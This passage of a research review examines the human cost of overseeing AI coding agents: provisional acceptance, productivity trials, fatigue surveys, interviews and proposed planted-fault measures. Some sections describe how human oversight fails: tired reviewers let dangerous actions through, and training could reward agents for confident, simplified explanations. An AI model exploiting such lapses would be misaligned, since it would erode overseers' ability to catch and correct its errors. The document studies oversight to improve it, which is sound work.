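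The acceptance rate for code suggestions measures whether people like them, but the same rate for permission requests doesn't measure oversight. Ignoring a suggestion takes no effort, whereas refusing an agent's command can stop the work, and the person may then have to explain what the agent should do instead. This gives people a reason to approve commands that they never had for accepting code.

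### Checking that happens after acceptance

Even with simple code suggestions, people often do their checking after they accept. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured this by having 21 programmers each do a coding task of up to about 20 minutes with Copilot. Right afterwards, the programmers watched a recording of their screen, split into segments wherever Copilot had shown a suggestion or they had responded to one. They labeled each segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code, waiting for a suggestion or checking one.

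Checking Copilot's suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code took 14%. Activities that existed only because of Copilot, including writing prompts and editing its suggestions, took just over half of the session.

One label was for accepting a suggestion without fully checking it and planning to check later. Programmers did this 61 times, sometimes because they wanted to see the code in color, which makes it easier to read, and sometimes because Copilot offered one line at a time and a line made no sense until the next few had arrived.

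A timer that stops when the person accepts the suggestion gives an average of 3.25 seconds for these cases. Including later checking raises the average to 15.21 seconds. Even when programmers had checked a suggestion before accepting it, they went back to it 19% of the time, which raised the average checking time from 3.96 seconds to 7.03.

Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion before deciding whether to keep it, which Mozannar and colleagues conclude inflates accept rates. Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

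Their method probably misses some checking as well. Each segment could have only one label, and typing took priority, so if someone studied a suggestion for ten seconds and then wrote a line of their own, the whole segment counted as writing. The study also had no sessions without Copilot, so it can't show whether the checking was worthwhile. Participants had to recall what they had been thinking, which is feasible for a 12-minute session but would be much harder for a day with an agent.

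Later data from ordinary work fit the idea that acceptance is often provisional. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) analyzed 53,600 edits that developers made after accepting AI suggestions. Most edits came within 15 minutes, and more than half changed what the code did. The first edit to a suggestion removed it entirely 21% of the time.

With an agent, the gap between accepting and checking can be much longer. The invoice developer approved one installation during her hour, then spent about 26 minutes checking the result. A timer on the permission prompt would have recorded about 90 seconds.

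### Counting the code that survives

Mozannar and colleagues suggest correcting for postponed checking by measuring how much accepted code is still there after a set time, such as ten minutes. This is an improvement because it excludes code that someone accepts and immediately deletes, but it can still count code that remains because nobody looked at it.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real conversations with coding agents, found that 59.4% of the code agents wrote ended up in what users saved to their projects. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent writes essentially all the code, the figure was 65%. According to the study, the higher figure could mean that the agents did better work or that users examined it less, which is the same ambiguity the accept rate has.

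The results also depend on how researchers measure code survival. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same code from Devin, an autonomous coding agent, can appear to last longer than human code or to need changes sooner. The results vary widely between projects too. In one, developers later modified 17% of the lines that agents had written under human supervision and 93% of the lines people had written. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%, but the 73% is based on only 30 lines.

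In that study, people made almost nine in ten of the later changes to agents' code, which is a more useful measure of how much work oversight takes. Some of these changes would have been ordinary maintenance, which human-written code also needs, but none would appear in a log of the original session.

Another possible measure is whether a project accepts the agent's work. Developers usually submit changes as a pull request, a proposal that someone can review before merging it into the project. Pull requests are often merged without a second person's approval. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined pull requests in which agents tried to make software run faster. Of those that were merged, the person operating the agent did the merging in 81% of cases for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. A merge doesn't show whether that person reviewed the code carefully first.

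Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted automatic checks submit about 25% more pull requests. This figure is open to the same doubt, because it measures output, and the customers who adopted the feature may have been the most productive to begin with.

### Believed and measured time

If a tool reduces people's work, they should finish tasks sooner. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that tested this for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

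Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had cut it by 20%.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs. This low rate could be a sign of diligent oversight, and the developers' own accounts support that reading, since 75% said they read every line the AI wrote and all said they had to modify its code. But the low rate also reflected poor output. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the changes away and doing it himself.

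The researchers also labeled screen recordings in detail. When AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work and about 4% waiting for it. As a rough illustration, a task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with it, including about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up. Those 11 minutes are more than half as long as the 19-minute slowdown, but they didn't necessarily cause it, because developers also spent time writing prompts and saved some time on coding and searching for information.

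The 9% is well below the 22.4% that Mozannar and colleagues found for checking alone. The difference doesn't mean the METR developers were less careful. Their tasks averaged two hours, they could choose not to use AI, and the two studies divided the work into different activities.

The measured slowdown is out of date, because the developers mainly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and newer agents are far more capable. The developers also knew their large projects unusually well. Their mistaken belief about the speedup is the more lasting result. METR (2025) called the finding that people are bad at estimating their own speedup "much more robust" than the claim that AI slows developers down. This is a reason for studies of oversight not to rely on people's own estimates of the time an agent saves them.

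### Why time became harder to measure

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for those ten (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for half their tasks, and the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours alone. So the trial was missing many of the tasks where AI helped most. METR believes developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year before, but considers its data only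 very weak evidence of how much faster.

Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. The invoice developer has the same problem, since she could report the full 60 minutes or the roughly 42 she spent on the agent. Reporting 60 gives the agent no credit for the work she did on her bug report, but reporting 42 leaves out the time she took to find her place in it again. Developers who run several agents have to make this choice for each one.

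In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speedup of three times, but only a 1.4 to 2 times gain in the value of the work. People may be using AI to speed up tasks that weren't very important. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

Measuring one developer's time also leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but pull request review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. These are a vendor's figures and they don't isolate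 the effect of AI. Longer reviews could mean colleagues were reading more carefully or the code was harder to understand, and the rise in bugs and incidents suggests the extra time wasn't enough to prevent more problems.

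## Surveys, interviews and field studies of people who oversee AI

Someone who supervises agents every day may go home exhausted, worry about code they approved, or lose skills they no longer use. A log of one session can't record any of this, and most experiments end within a few hours, so researchers have mostly studied these longer-lasting effects by asking people about them. This research is very new. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) reviewed what people had written by summer 2025 about the burden of checking AI's work in software engineering, and found only eight sources that qualified, seven of them posts by practitioners.

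### "Brain fry"

The best-known survey is *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and the University of California, Riverside. It covered 1,488 full-time US workers and defined brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it at some point. People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog and headaches. One finance director could no longer tell whether a piece of work made sense and had to leave it until the next day.

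To answer yes, people have to report that they were mentally tired and also judge that the cause was using or overseeing AI too much. The question doesn't separate using AI from overseeing it, so a marketer who spent an afternoon rewriting slogans with a chatbot counts the same as a developer who supervised six agents. Marketing had the highest rate of any field, at 26%, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. The question also covers a person's whole experience with AI, so the 14% includes people who felt this way for only one afternoon.

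The comparisons between workers who oversee AI more and those who oversee it less are more relevant to AI agents. In *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, Rogelberg (2026) gives reading and interpreting a language model's text as an example of work with more oversight, and letting an agent complete administrative tasks as an example with less. The table also includes figures on errors from The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry* and on decision fatigue from Werner's *AI Overuse Can Cause Cognitive Fatigue in Workers*.

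| What workers reported | Groups compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | High and low oversight | 14% more with high oversight |
| Mental fatigue | High and low oversight | 12% more |
| Information overload | High and low oversight | 19% more |
| Major errors | With and without brain fry | 39% more with brain fry |
| Decision fatigue | With and without brain fry | 33% more |
| Intention to quit | With and without brain fry | 34% against 25% |

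Workers also rated their productivity from 1 to 5. According to Isarta's *Brain Fry*, the average was 3.3 for people with one AI tool, 3.8 with two, 4.1 with three and 3.7 with four or more. People with four or more tools still rated themselves higher than people with one, although Rogelberg writes that productivity "plummeted" after three. Each average comes from a different group of people, so the averages don't show that a fourth tool would make anyone less productive. Some workers may have tried a fourth because the first three weren't helping. The survey also doesn't show how many agents one person can supervise, because it counted tools, and a developer can run ten agents in one program.

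### What one survey can support

Bedard and colleagues surveyed people once, in January 2026, so they can't show that overseeing AI caused the fatigue. Suppose fatigue averages 3.6 out of 5 in hectic jobs and 2.7 in calm ones, regardless of how much AI people oversee. If 70% of high-oversight workers and 30% of low-oversight workers had hectic jobs, the two groups would average 3.33 and 2.97. They would differ by 12%, as in the survey, even though oversight had no effect. Researchers can adjust only for the job differences they asked about.

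The error figure is the least certain because people reported their own mistakes. In the coding experiment with silent defects, most people who missed a defect were confident in their work. Tired workers might therefore underreport their errors, or they might remember more because of a bad week. The Work Forward writes that brain fry "generates" the extra errors, but the abstract of the original article reports only a correlation.

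BCG also has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on how to use AI. Bedard told Rogelberg that companies should redesign jobs and train people in planning and setting priorities, which is advice a consultancy can sell. This is a reason to want someone else to repeat the survey, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

Still, the survey gives reasonable evidence that a noticeable minority of AI users recognize this kind of fatigue, and that people who do more oversight report more strain. The fatigue may not last long, since Gabriella Rosen Kellerman, one of the researchers, told Isarta that it goes away when people take a break. She and her colleagues distinguish it from burnout, which is chronic. People who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had lower burnout scores, but not lower mental fatigue scores, according to an excerpt in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain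 Fry"*, a blog post about the article.

### Contrary results

According to an excerpt in beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), some earlier studies of AI and burnout link AI to less exhaustion and others link it to more, sometimes in the same populations.

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed the same 95 professional software engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. The engineers rated AI's effect on their cognitive load on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). Their ratings averaged 3.74 the first time and 3.60 the second, so on average they thought AI made their work less mentally demanding. The small decline wasn't statistically significant.

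However, the share of respondents who said AI had worsened at least one of mental effort, speed of feedback and uninterrupted concentration rose over six months from 14% to 27%, or from about 13 people to 25. Loss of concentration was the most common complaint. One engineer was less often "in the zone" because they switched to other things while the AI produced code. The share who said AI made them more productive stayed at 84%, so a company that asked only about productivity would have noticed no change.

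The study had no comparison group, and most participants changed which tools they used between the two surveys, so the decline might come from the new tools rather than prolonged use. GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT were the most common tools, so the results are weak evidence about supervising today's agents.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the brain fry survey. Vella and Blincoe asked people to compare working with AI to working without it, while Bedard and colleagues compared AI users who did more oversight with those who did less. AI could make a job easier overall even if overseeing it is the most tiring part.

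An eight-month study of a 200-person US technology company, led from the University of California, Berkeley, had results closer to those of the brain fry survey. Rogelberg reports that the study found AI intensified people's work. Employees processed more information and had less separation between work and the rest of their lives.

### Where the effort goes

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* gives a more detailed account of what overseers do. Three Microsoft researchers conducted the study, which draws on hour-long interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. They identified four kinds of oversight work:

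- setting limits and writing standing instructions before giving the agent a task
- planning the task together with the agent
- watching the agent while it works
- reviewing the result

The developers rarely watched agents at work, perhaps because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly. They put much of their effort in before the agents started. One described a file of basic instructions about the project as "the most important asset" and said he was constantly improving it. Others listed things the agent must never delete, or wrote the hardest part of the code themselves to show the agent what they wanted.

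Developers often had to review the result more than once. When an agent fixed a mistake, they felt they had to review all the code again, because the agent might also have changed something else. A message as short as "fix it" could therefore create as much work as the original request. Developers also found unfamiliar code slow to change. One spent "quite a bit of time" changing a font size because they hadn't written the code.

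To keep up, developers assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries instead of reading everything. In unfamiliar areas they tended to trust the agent. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said. He may have been right, but someone who barely knows a language can read every line and still not recognize a mistake.

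These interviews can't show how often the shortcuts fail. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company, and nearly all used agents several times a week. The researchers acknowledge that the four categories partly reflect the interviewer's questions, which covered what people did before, during and after an agent's work.

Surveys that use traditional categories of work may miss some of the effort of overseeing AI. In Vella and Blincoe's second survey, 82% of engineers said they spent less time writing code, but the average rating for time spent reviewing code was only slightly above "about the same". Engineers may not think of checking an AI's suggestion as "code review". Vella and Blincoe propose a separate category, "supervisory engineering work", for directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes.

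### Answering for work someone else did

When an agent writes the code, the developer who submits it is still responsible for it. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) examines how this responsibility affects people at a Danish software company with 1,200 employees. The company makes software for public health and taxation, where mistakes can have legal or safety consequences. The researchers interviewed 21 people about a year after the company began promoting AI, and 12 of them later commented on the findings.

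All ten software engineers expressed anxiety about accountability, and seven described a heavier cognitive load. One planned to use Claude to work out how to handle phone notifications, which he didn't know how to do himself. He was relieved to have the help but wondered whether he could vouch for the result. "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong," he said.

This anxiety leads to more checking. One engineer reads AI-written code line by line because he is accountable for it, and another said the work would be much faster if engineers weren't responsible for what the AI produced. Timing the work would measure the extra checking but not the worry that remains afterwards.

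Unclear rules made the problem worse. Some employees avoided AI because they didn't know what the company allowed. A test manager avoided more ambitious uses, believing she would be more vulnerable after a mistake because "a tester is easier to fire than an architect".

The finding that all ten engineers were anxious calls for some caution. Alami and colleagues counted anyone who mentioned anxiety at least once, and their interview guide asked directly what it was like to be responsible for code one hadn't written. The company's AI program director recruited the participants and knew who they were, which may have made some less candid. Anxiety was less common in other jobs. Two of five senior managers and one of three testers mentioned it, and none of the three architects did.

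Reducing this anxiety wouldn't always improve oversight. In Skitka's flight-simulator experiment, students who felt they could off-load responsibility onto the automated aid tended to make more errors. An engineer who worries about approving bad code has a reason to look for mistakes. But worry does little good when the person can't act on it, for example because nobody will tell them which data the agent may use.

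### A manageable but tedious job

Oversight can also be unpleasant without being especially difficult. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. As part of their job, the tutors read anonymous conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students, and each had to comment on at least five a week. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

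The tutors found the workload manageable but complained that the task was repetitive. They also couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. The lecturer wanted to judge the quality of the comments before using them, so the assistant changed only once, near the end of the study. One tutor said the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In the weekly meetings, the tutors talked about the task less and less.

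Faas and colleagues then changed the software. One feature let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the task more interesting, and another let them share conversations with one another, which created a sense of community. But the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered.

A workload score alone would not have revealed a problem with this job. The study didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it can't show whether boredom made their oversight worse. Letting people choose what to review might leave mistakes in the dullest conversations unread. The study covered only eight tutors on one course, so its results are mainly useful for identifying problems to look for elsewhere. Many jobs that involve reading an agent's past actions could be just as repetitive.

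### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage goes beyond fatigue or boredom and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*. As a system takes over more work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what the system is doing. When something goes wrong, the operator has to step in, often in a rare and difficult situation that requires the skills they have stopped using.

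The developer in the invoice example noticed a rounding mistake and fixed it by hand. She may have recognized it because she had often written similar code. After several years of leaving that code to agents, she might miss the same mistake. The agents would probably make fewer mistakes by then, but that would also give her less practice finding them.

Mitchell and colleagues also raise the risk of a feedback loop. Companies often train AI systems on people's reactions to them. If tired overseers approve anything that sounds confident, training could reward agents for confident, simplified explanations, which would make careful checking even less likely. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

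Their slogan covers several problems with different remedies. An overseer may be tired, in which case a break should help. They may not know the code an agent has written, in which case they need time to study it. Or they may have become a worse programmer, which would take much longer to reverse. Someone who has only ever worked with agents may never have learned to program.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other kinds of automation and AI use as evidence of lasting skill loss, along with a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The essay study is about letting AI do a task, which differs from checking its work closely. Developers keep practicing how to read code if they read an agent's code carefully rather than approving it without looking. Some of the harm that Mitchell and colleagues attribute to oversight may therefore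 come from a lack of oversight.

The engineers at the Danish company worried about losing their skills. One starts each day by writing code by hand because "if you don't use it, you lose it". A test engineer tries to solve problems herself before asking AI. Nobody tested whether the engineers' abilities had declined. The time spent practicing is also part of the burden of using agents. Twenty minutes a day would add up to 100 minutes over a five-day week.

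The coding experiment with silent defects offers some indirect evidence. More skilled programmers caught more defects, so losing skill would probably make someone a worse overseer. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, but the experiment was too small and too short to rule out a slow decline.

Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize actions during a long, fast-moving task. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. This argument is less convincing because some of those changes could make agents easier to check or reduce mistakes.

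Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that better explanations and records of an agent's actions will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but say that explanations can be wrong and that people need skill and attention to notice. To people who expect better-aligned AI to make human oversight unnecessary, they answer that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They add that training AI to produce what people approve of can't replace oversight if people approve things without checking them.

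### Does delegation free attention?

A more optimistic view is that handing routine work to an agent leaves people with more attention for important decisions. The lower burnout among workers who used AI for repetitive tasks is consistent with this, as is the experience of an architect at the Danish company who could now build prototypes without waiting for a programmer. "I suddenly had a developer in my back pocket," he said. Many of his engineering colleagues were less pleased because AI had taken over the work they most enjoyed. Whether delegation helps someone seems to depend partly on which part of their job they give up.

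People also don't necessarily spend the time AI frees on harder problems. An engineer at the same company said AI had made him work harder because he felt he ought to do more now that he could. In Skitka's experiment, students with an aid that watched the gauges for them did no better on their other task.

Routine work may even be useful as rest. In *AI promises to free workers from grunt work*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports psychologists' warnings that the brain needs mindless tasks to recover. This could explain why workers who handed repetitive tasks to AI had lower burnout but no less mental fatigue. If a developer used to alternate between difficult design work and simple edits, giving the edits to an agent could leave her with design and checking all day. Nobody has tested this explanation in the survey data, and those workers may instead have taken on more work.

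Delegation could also help at first and cause problems later. A developer who stops writing database code may make better design decisions this year because she has more time to think, but in three years she may be worse at spotting an agent's database mistakes.

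## What an oversight study should measure

An interaction count can improve while oversight gets worse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

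The rules cut permission prompts by 39%, from 18.0 to 10.9 per person. But people's total time was not reliably lower, counting the time spent setting the rules, and the share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead did so because someone approved them at the prompt, so careless rules weren't the main reason.

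Yan could see this because the study measured unwanted actions blocked, required actions completed and total time, as well as prompts. The two sets of measures proposed below extend that list. Each measure has a precedent in published research, but the combination is new and untested.

### The minimum set

Suppose researchers want to compare two versions of a coding agent. Each participant uses both versions, in random order, on similar tasks, and does their own work, such as fixing a bug, while the agent runs. The researchers measure time, errors, resumption lag and workload.

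Active time includes writing the request, setting rules, answering questions, reading and testing. A screen recording with time-stamped editor events captures most of it. Reading time is harder to measure because someone with code on the screen may not be reading it. Participants can watch parts of the recording afterwards and label what they were doing, as the programmers in the Copilot study by Mozannar and colleagues did. Active time measures how much of a person's day the agent takes up, but not whether they used that time well. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

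To measure reviewers' accuracy, researchers need to plant errors among sound work and report both a detection rate and a false rejection rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so a detection rate means little without a description of the planted errors.

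In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI reviewer caught 71. The study didn't measure false alarms, so that figure is hard to interpret.

Detection also depends on what people have to do when they find a fault. MCML, a German machine-learning research center, describes a study in which people corrected fewer AI errors when flagging one also meant typing the right value. Researchers should therefore record separately whether someone noticed a fault, whether they rejected the work and whether they repaired it.

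To measure resumption lag, researchers log when the person finishes with the agent and when they next do something on their own task. The first edit or test is a better endpoint than a click on the window, which is too weak a sign of resuming. The person's own task has to be real enough that they care about losing their place, and researchers should also score the quality of that work, because a quick return can lead to mistakes. Giving participants a task of their own is the largest departure from existing experiments with agents. In the silent-defect experiment, for example, participants had no other work to return to.

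The NASA-TLX questionnaire adds people's own ratings of how demanding the work was. Participants should complete it after each block of supervision, before they learn which faults they missed. Researchers should report the six ratings separately.

### The fuller set

The minimum set fits into a one- or two-hour session. These additions take more time and equipment, but they cover effects that a short session is likely to miss.

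| Addition | How to collect it | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection-response task | Time people's button presses in response to a buzzer while they supervise | Signs of effort that people may not notice or report | The buzzer is an extra task, and typing gets in the way of the button |
| Long sessions | Follow people for a half or full day, with faults at random times | Whether they catch fewer faults as the day goes on | Practice can hide fatigue, and the most tired people may drop out |
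| Several agents | Have the same person supervise one, two and four agents | Fan-out, and what happens to detection as it rises | Easy, independent tasks make supervision look easier than it is |
| Next-day follow-up | Ask people to explain and change the agent's code without its help | Lost understanding, lingering fatigue and work passed to colleagues | People also forget code they wrote themselves |

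The students in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* were mostly reading, so typing rarely interfered with pressing the button, but someone directing an agent may type much more. A foot pedal might avoid this conflict, though researchers would first have to compare it with the standard button.

Long sessions would provide data on reviewer fatigue that current models of oversight lack. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a reviewer who catches everything up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. When the limit is 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions get through if the software sends every action to the reviewer, but only 42% if it sends 64% of them. The extra reviews make the simulated system less safe because they tire the reviewer. Turan says this fatigue curve is an assumption and calls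 for a study of real reviewers.

An oversight study should give every participant the same number of prompts and record how often they reject legitimate requests throughout the session. That would help explain any drop in detection later on, which Anthropic's experiment with planted commands did not do.

The next-day follow-up is the least tested of the four. The day after the invoice developer uses the agent, researchers might give her ten minutes to explain how her program handles refunds, then ask her to make a small change by hand. She would do the same for a feature she had written herself, to separate the effect of delegation from ordinary forgetting. Researchers could also ask how long her colleague spent reviewing the code and whether it needed repairs.

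### Two ways to ask questions

An invented example shows how these measures can change a conclusion. A developer spends the morning on her own work while an agent builds a feature. With protocol A, the agent interrupts her six times, and each time she needs two minutes to answer and four to resume her work. With protocol B, the agent saves 15 simpler questions and asks them together. She answers each in a minute and resumes her work only once.

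A = 6 × (2 + 4) = 36 minutes

B = 15 × 1 + 4 = 19 minutes

Protocol A looks better on both the number of questions (6 against 15) and answering time (12 minutes against 15). Protocol B is faster overall only once the time spent resuming is counted, and it stays faster as long as resuming takes more than 36 seconds. The resumption lag therefore determines which protocol is faster, but a study doesn't need to measure it very precisely.

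Now suppose the agent's work contains two faults each morning. The developer misses an average of 0.5 of them with protocol A and 1.0 with protocol B, perhaps because she hurries through the long batch. If the damage from a fault can be expressed as minutes of repair, then:

total cost = oversight minutes + missed faults × damage per fault

| Damage per missed fault | Protocol A | Protocol B | Lower cost |
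|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 minutes | 19 minutes | B |
| 10 minutes | 41 | 29 | B |
| 34 minutes | 53 | 53 | Tie |
| 2 hours | 96 | 139 | A |

Protocol B saves 17 minutes but lets through half a fault more, so the two are equally good if letting one fault through is as bad as spending 34 more minutes on oversight (17 ÷ 0.5). Protocol B would suit a team whose typical fault is a badly placed button, but protocol A would be better for a team that might send customers a month of invoices without tax.

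This calculation leaves out false rejections and the time the agent spends waiting for its batch of answers. It also counts a minute of easy reading the same as a minute of exhausting reading, so the study needs workload ratings too. Converting some damage, such as a leak of customers' private data, into repair time requires a judgment about how bad it is.

### Learning from fake bombs

Planting faults can change how carefully people check. Frequent faults make participants suspicious, and because of the rare-target effect, people may catch a larger share of the faults than they would at work. An experiment can also make people less careful. One participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues put in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes".

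Airports have long dealt with a similar problem, because security screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener caught it, and gives the screener feedback. Under European Union rules, many airports give extra training to screeners who catch too few of these images and require them to pass a test before returning to work.

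*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied one European airport where screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the projected images, a sample that deliberately included extra missed threats. After correction for this, 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray and 8% for those with a bag or suitcase.

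Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how often screeners would catch real threats, since odd images should be easier to spot. They still consider the rate useful for comparing screeners, because those who catch more projected threats also do better on a certification test. Similarly, a planted-error study of AI agents can give good evidence that people catch more faults with one interface than with another, even if neither detection rate matches the rate in ordinary work.

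Airports use fake threats to make screeners more alert, partly by making threats less rare. Researchers who want to know how alert people normally are must instead keep planted faults rare and delay feedback until the end of the study. A company could use both approaches at different times, first to measure how alert its developers are and then to train them.

A study of agent oversight could insert occasional faults into real work to see whether employees catch them, with their general consent but without telling them when. The software would stop each planted command from running and remove each planted bug before release. Faults based on an agent's past mistakes would look more realistic than invented ones. The planted faults should include omissions, such as a refund the program never subtracts, as well as wrong code.

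Researchers shouldn't use AI reviewers to decide which errors are hard for people to catch. Every system in Litvak's study missed the same seven of the 100 errors, and all seven were omissions, meaning information deleted from a paper. People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of errors, whether the draft stated something false or left something out.

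Several people should also agree beforehand that each planted fault is a fault. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 agent actions. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the most cautious called 45 safe. Human experts might agree more closely, but a study that counts disagreements about acceptable risk as missed errors will underestimate how well its participants catch errors.

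### How many people the study needs

Detection rates from small studies are imprecise. If each person sees one planted error, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

Here p is the detection rate and n is the number of people. With 36 people and a detection rate of 40%, the margin is about 16 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 24% to 56%. With 1,053 people and a rate of 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, the margin is about two points. Reducing the margin to five points at a 40% detection rate would take about 370 people.

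Comparing two protocols requires even more people. If each person saw one planted error, researchers would need about 390 people with each protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of planted errors caught.

The invented protocols had detection rates of 75% and 50%. If 36 people had tried each protocol, the 25-point difference would have had a margin of error of about 22 points. The protocols could then break even at anywhere from 18 minutes to more than four hours of damage per fault. The study would have shown fairly convincingly that people miss more faults with protocol B, but a team whose faults typically take an hour to repair still wouldn't know which protocol to choose.

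Giving each person several planted errors is cheaper than recruiting more people. With two errors each, the margin of error for 36 people falls from 16 percentage points to about 11, if a person's chance of catching one error doesn't depend on whether they catch the other. In practice, careful people tend to catch both, so the improvement is smaller. More errors also make participants more suspicious.

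Researchers also need a variety of faults. Detection rates in the silent-defect experiment varied widely between tasks, though Dissanayake and colleagues say this variation did not appear in their pilot. If they had used only the hardest task, adding a thousand participants would have given them a very precise estimate of the detection rate for one unusually difficult bug.

When faults are rare, a study needs many more prompts. If one permission prompt in 200 is a planted fault, collecting 370 decisions on faults takes 74,000 prompts. A laboratory would struggle to run that many, but a large company could collect them over several months of ordinary work.

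### Why simulated users can't replace people

Language models that play the user are far cheaper than human participants but are poor substitutes for them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks that researchers usually give to simulated customers. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their information up front, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change approach quietly instead of objecting. This made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often than with people.

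In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Compared with real people, simulated users made agents look worse on difficult tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

Better simulators may fix some of these problems, but they won't reproduce human fatigue. A language model may do worse late in a very long conversation, but not because it has been awake for hours or is distracted by unfinished work. A researcher can instruct it to become careless after 50 prompts, but the results would then show the effects of that instruction, as Turan's simulation does, not when people become careless.

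Human lapses are also hard to imitate with an AI reviewer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in AI-written briefs and limited how many times an AI reviewer could look up the correct values. The reviewer caught 0% of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. It caught the error every time it checked a wrong figure. People are less consistent. In the silent-defect experiment, they sometimes ran a test that exposed the bug but didn't recognize what it showed. *Counting the Bandages* states that its test provides no direct evidence about people.

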